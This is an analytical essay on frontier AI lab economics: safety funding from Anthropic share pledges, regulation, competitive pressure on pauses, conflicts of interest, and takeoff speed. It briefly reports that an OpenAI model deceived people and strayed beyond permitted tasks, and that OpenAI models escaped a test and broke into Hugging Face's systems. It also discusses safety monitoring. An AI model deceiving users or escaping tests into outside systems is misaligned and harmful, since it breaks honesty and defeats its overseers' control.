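The Public Benefit Fund gains more from a rise in Anthropic's value than it loses from a fall. Anthropic's board may give it another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board gave the fund the extra 2 percent, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice its value at $83 a share.

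The founders' contribution is the least certain. The prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the offering to sell. Their pledged shares are also worth more than all the shares Anthropic sold to the public in November, so selling them quickly would push down the price.

The value of these gifts depends on investors' forecasts, which could be wrong. A donor who sells at $83 keeps the cash even if the company later proves to be worth half as much, and the buyers bear the loss. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that labs will keep little of the value they create, much of the money for AI safety depends on donors selling before investors reach the same conclusion.

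Much of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Amodei made the pledge mainly out of concern about the concentration of wealth, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The Public Benefit Fund may support ordinary charities or give money directly to groups of people. In October, Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

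Even a small part of the $249 billion would be a lot of money for AI safety. If donors spent 5 percent of it each year and gave a tenth of that to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.2 billion a year. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, so this would be more than $1 million per person. With that much funding, the field would be short of trained people and good projects, and some of the money would only raise salaries.

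### Public money, rules and liability

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025. That is about $90 million, less than Anthropic spends on safety compute in three weeks by the estimate above, and roughly one twenty-thousandth of British public spending. Britain could easily afford ten times as much, whoever keeps the gains from AI. The institute's growth depends more on how much ministers care about the risk and whether it can hire people whom labs pay far more.

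Rules can direct much larger sums to safety without using public money, if the penalties are high enough to matter. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them, but its fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is less than eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

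Liability is a weaker incentive when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a lab's model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. If the lab expected to pay in full, it would spend up to $50 million a year to remove the risk. But a lab worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so it would spend only up to $10 million a year and would not buy a safeguard that costs $30 million a year. A lab worth $1.5 trillion would buy it. If the gains from AI go to chipmakers or customers rather than to labs, lawmakers would therefore need to require insurance or specific precautions instead of relying on damages.

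### Does competition squeeze out safety?

A lab that uses compute for safety has less left for building a better model. If customers move to whichever model is best, the careful lab loses revenue and can afford less research of any kind, including safety research. Competition could then drive careful labs out of business or lead them to be less careful.

The strength of this pressure depends on how far the safety work sets a lab back. You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a lab that gives 6 percent of its research compute to safety is about 16 days behind where it would otherwise be. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers. If it covered everything,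 and OpenAI's compute kept growing threefold a year, the delay would be about two months. A pause sets a lab back much further. A lab that is three months ahead and stops for six months ends up three months behind.

This may explain why Anthropic kept its safety research but gave up its promise to pause. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. At about the same time, however, Anthropic let the Pentagon blacklist it rather than allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons, so it was still willing to lose business over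 some principles.

The reply is that customers and regulators want safe products, so a careless lab loses business as well. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

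OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold, while Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. So a lab can pause alone, at least briefly. But OpenAI paused after its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. OpenAI also says it will not charge customers for the new monitoring, so they are not yet paying for it directly.

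The two companies' decisions are easier to reconcile if we ask who would suffer the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $100 million a year. If it prevents $300 million of mistaken payments by customers' AI agents, customers will pay extra for it, and competition pushes labs to add it. If it stops criminals from using the model to attack hospitals that buy nothing from the lab, hardly any customer will pay extra, and a competitor without it can charge less. The harm from a model that deceives its users is mostly of the first kind. The catastrophes that Anthropic's promise to pause was meant to prevent are mostly of the second kind, where only rules, liability or the conscience of a lab's managers can get the safeguard added. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, and wondered whether labs would rethink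 their guardrails as competition grows, including from Chinese open models.

A common standard would remove the disadvantage of going first. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three labs hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Even if all three follow its standards, a voluntary body cannot bind labs that don't join.

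### Researchers whose money comes from lab shares

Suppose a safety researcher owns $5 million of shares in the lab that employs them and finds a flaw that should delay a release. If the news would cut the share price by 10 percent, reporting the flaw would cost the researcher $500,000.

Researchers outside the labs can face the same problem through their donors. If a law that banned the largest training runs halved Anthropic's value, it would also cut the value of pledged gifts by about $124 billion. A group that depends on those gifts and campaigns for the law would lose income if it passed. Even if no donor threatens the group, donors may prefer to fund research that helps labs build safer products rather than campaigns to stop labs building.

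The field's main funders already have ties to AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. That researcher, Dario Amodei, and his sister, Daniela, later helped found Anthropic.

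There is little direct evidence that this money has changed what AI safety researchers conclude, but research in medicine gives a reason to worry. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked than studies with other funding.

The most common response is for funders to disclose their lab shares, but this only warns readers of a possible bias. A funder can go further by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments, so that its budget no longer depends on one company. Moskovitz has reportedly moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the amount available for grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

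Some evaluators refuse the labs' money. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. It is one of four groups now examining OpenAI's systems from inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules address individual assessors' interests, but OpenAI still controls the access they need to do the work.

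Defenders of lab money also argue that there would be much less research without it, and that people who work at labs know things outsiders cannot. Tallinn originally invested in AI companies partly to influence them and to displace investors who cared less about safety. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that the strategy had failed.

Public funding doesn't depend on share prices, but governments want things from labs too. Britain's February 2025 announcement renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute also included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

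## What the division of gains implies for takeoff speed

Safety researchers need time as well as money, and how much time they have depends on takeoff speed. Takeoff has two meanings. An ability takeoff is the move from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable. An economic takeoff is the move from AI's first visible effects on growth to growth much faster than the world has ever had. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than present growth of about 3 percent a year, at which world output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would require about 19 percent a year.

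AI capabilities could take off years before the economy does. A lab might have a system that outperforms its own researchers while hospitals and tax offices work much as they do now. The economy changes only when people use AI, so adopters' gains matter most for economic takeoff. Capabilities improve when labs get more compute and better ideas, which customers, investors or governments can fund.

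### The argument from history

The best-known case for a slow economic takeoff is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and its effects to arrive over decades. The historical part of their argument is that general purpose technologies pay off only after slow reorganisation, and that AI is one of them.

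History supports the premise that reorganisation takes decades, although this describes whole countries better than single firms. American factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors, but those near cheap hydropower switched within about ten, so part of the national delay came from waiting for cheap electricity rather than from failing to adapt. Large firms got the full benefit of their computers in five to seven years.

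To show that AI is similar, Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists as inventing methods, building products, getting people to use them, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit. Prospect reports that hospital AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because unusual situations kept arising on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of all working hours.

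Critics point out that AI spreads over networks that already exist, while a power company had to run a wire to every factory. AI therefore avoids the obstacle that Fiszbein and colleagues blamed for most of the delay in electrification. But most firms can already buy AI and still use it only lightly, so something else must be holding them back.

AI can also help with the reorganising. In the typical software project that Brynjolfsson described, redesigning work and training people made up about four fifths of the cost. If AI halved that part, the project would cost about 40 percent less. AI would do less to speed up a court's approval, a negotiation with staff or a manager's decision to trust the new system.

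An electric motor replaced only the shaft that drove a factory's machines, and the factory still needed its managers and workers. A firm run largely by AI agents could replace the whole factory, or at least the whole office, and would have no old routines to abandon. The economy would then change as fast as new firms could take customers from old ones. If new firms took 5 percent of old firms' remaining business each year, they would need more than thirteen years to win half the market. At 20 percent, they would need about three. Hospitals and banks are hard to displace this way, because a new one needs licences and the public's trust.

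This argument makes a quick economic takeoff less likely among established and regulated organisations, but it implies decades of delay only if AI is also bad at reorganising and running firms. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could differ in kind from earlier technologies even if its early effects are gradual.

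The argument from history is weak evidence about ability unless labs need outside users to improve their models. Narayanan and Kapoor think they do, because products improve through use. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which a lab develops superhuman AI largely in isolation. Labs might need outside users for feedback, or only for revenue.

### How customers' money becomes better models

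A lab's growing revenue from customers persuades investors to put in more money. The lab spends the money on compute and researchers, and the better model that results attracts more spending from customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, about 60 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Zinner's lower figure for all of the company's compute would put the share nearer 40 percent.

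Suppose a lab with $100 billion of revenue spends $60 billion on research, $15 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on everything else. If customers cut their spending by a fifth, revenue falls to $80 billion and the cost of serving them falls to $12 billion. If other costs stay the same, $43 billion remains for research, so the lab has to cut research by 28 percent unless investors make up the difference. If its research budget would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, the cut delays that growth by about three months.

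A lasting slowdown in growth does more damage than a single cut. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the lab would have four times its present compute after two years rather than sixteen times. Anthropic already expects its growth to slow. Kahn quotes the company's warning that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Investors can fund a lab for a while. Anthropic had about $131 billion in mid-2026 and expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. That money alone could pay for nearly three years of research if its research spending doubled every year, or about eighteen months if it quadrupled every year.

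A fall in demand could even help research briefly. A lab that has promised to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses the capacity can give the idle part to its researchers. The benefit lasts only as long as the lab can pay its bills.

The suppliers' share affects the loop too. Nvidia spends about $25 to make every $100 worth of chips it sells. If competition halved the price, the same budget would buy twice as many chips, which equals about six months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. But for now, TSMC and the memory makers cannot produce many more, so lower prices would mostly change who gets the chips. Suppliers' profits will slow the labs more once factories can meet demand, if suppliers can still charge so much.

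### Research that AI does for its makers

A lab can also use its models to do AI research. If better models speed up the research, and faster research produces better models, each improvement can lead to the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it does not require any outside firm to reorganise.

A lab that uses its own models is both supplier and adopter, so it keeps the gain, which never appears as revenue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. If running the models costs OpenAI the same share of its prices as it costs Anthropic, each day's use cost the company about $350. An outside firm would pay much closer to the full price for the same use.

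Models can now do much longer research tasks than they could a year ago. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At that pace, they would reach a working year in another 22 months.

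An earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable part of compute spending. METR's latest figure is still a tenfold increase a year, the same rate the post described.

The length of these tasks is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart are not always equal steps in ability.

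Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The task length at which agents succeed half the time on real work is therefore probably between two and four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. Success also varied a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs on the software that serves models to users.

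*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sceptical case from the same data. Benchmarks imply that agents can complete tasks, with an 80 percent success rate, that are 33 times as long as OpenAI measured for the same models and 41 times as long as Google measured. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted. Some of the gap may exist because people give agents tasks that nobody could finish, an objection Naam discusses.

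Progress inside OpenAI looks faster at lower success rates. Its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI's researchers may also have learned to choose more suitable tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement.

AI models still have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent designs were borderline, though, while those from a year earlier were clearly not good enough. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the speedup since 2024 may be smaller on tasks whose results are hard to check, because labs can most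 easily train models on tasks a computer can mark.

Takeoff speed depends on how much all this speeds up research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this. On clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help probably explains most of the increase. But it had no comparison group, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

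Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure. If the work Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make research go 1.9 times as fast, AI would have to remove 47 percent of the time it takes. Claude must therefore also speed up work that people lead, or something else, such as extra compute, explains part of the gain.

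OpenAI asked 101 of its staff how they value their agents. The median respondent would trade 40 percent of their team for three months of access to the best agents, which implies they think agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. But METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed, so self-reports like these deserve little weight.

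### Whether the loop speeds up or runs down

Even if AI did all the research at a lab, progress might slow, because each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes this with a number, r. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when a lab doubles all the research it has ever done. More efficient software lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes a different time from the one before:

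time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips until the software nears its limits. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that once AI had fully automated the research, there was about a 60 percent chance that this feedback loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

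The formula leaves out the compute that experiments need. The economist Charles Jones calls the slowest parts of a process its weak links. Suppose a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, and even a much better AI could not make it more than five times as fast. Researchers may find ways around weak links, for example by learning more from smaller experiments. Researchers at Forethought think that AI researchers would do a lot of this, while sceptics expect the shortage of chips to soon slow progress.

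*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. A bottleneck might also appear only when AI does most of the work, since removing the easiest 26 percent of the work shows little about the hardest 10 percent.

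Weak links matter even more for the whole economy. Suppose software accounts for 2 percent of an economy's spending, and software and other goods are moderately poor substitutes for each other. In a standard version of Jones's reasoning, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because people would still need food, buildings and care. A very large economic takeoff requires AI that can do most kinds of work, including physical work.

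In GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, growth can become very fast, but the economy must first build enough compute. Larger training runs let AI take over more tasks, and each task still needs chips to run on. GATE also assumes that faster investment costs more, so a country that tries to triple its data centres in one year pays more for them than a country that takes three years. Under these assumptions, whoever owns scarce chips and power gains a great deal during the buildup.

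The labs could also choose to go slower. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down. In November Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and pass each limit only after showing that they can understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer shares the aim but replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this measure misses what models learn in the later stage of training. Profit makes such an agreement harder, since a lab with much to gain from leading gives up more by waiting.

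### Which outcomes fit together

The table sets out four combinations of the two speeds.

| Ability | Economy | What would have to be true | Who would probably gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Research meets weak links, and firms reorganise at their usual pace | Chipmakers until supply catches up, then customers |
| Slow | Fast | Firms learn to get far more out of models close to today's | The leading adopters, then their customers |
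| Fast | Slow | Labs automate research, while law, trust and physical work hold back its use | Chipmakers, and lab owners through share prices |
| Fast | Fast | AI reorganises firms or replaces them, and there is enough compute to run it | Owners of compute and of any lab with a lasting lead |

A fast economic takeoff driven by models close to today's is the least likely of the four. It would need firms to reorganise far faster than they ever have, with little new help from AI.

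Fast AI progress alongside slow economic growth is unstable because it depends on investors paying for compute while customers cover only part of the bill, as at OpenAI now. If customers gained little for several years, investors would probably lose patience before the labs reached their goal. One exception is a software loop with r above 1, which could run on chips the labs already had. A government that wanted the technology for defence could also replace the investors.

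Customers could keep most of the gains in any of the four cases. If three labs improved equally fast, competition would pass most of the value on to customers, whatever the pace. So Garicano and Saa-Requejo could be right about labs' profits but wrong about the speed of progress, if they expected it to be gradual.

### What large lab profits would reveal

Nordhaus's formula for an innovator's profit margin gives a reason to doubt that rising profits at the labs mean takeoff has begun, because profit is a much better measure of how far ahead a lab is than of how fast the whole field is moving. Suppose a lab keeps half of each gain at first, its models make customers 10 percent more productive each year, and its share decays at 60 percent a year. Its margin over costs is then 10 percent. If progress doubles to 20 percent with the same decay, the margin rises to 25 percent. But if rivals speed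 up too and the decay also doubles, to 120 percent, the margin is 10 percent again.

Profits can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a shortage of compute or customers who find it hard to leave. Microsoft and Intel earned exceptional profits for decades while computers changed the economy slowly.

Profit affects takeoff speed mainly through reinvestment. A dollar of profit buys no more compute than a dollar from investors, and by the middle of 2026 Anthropic had received far more money from investors than from customers. Profit does make funding more secure, because a lab that funds itself can keep growing when share prices fall. If a lab paid its profits to shareholders, as Nvidia does with part of its own, those profits would not speed up its progress.

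During the fastest takeoff in AI abilities, a lab's revenue could fall and its losses grow just as its lead was growing fastest. If its models were improving themselves quickly, the lab would have good reason to spend every dollar on compute. It might also stop selling access to its best model to save the chips for research.
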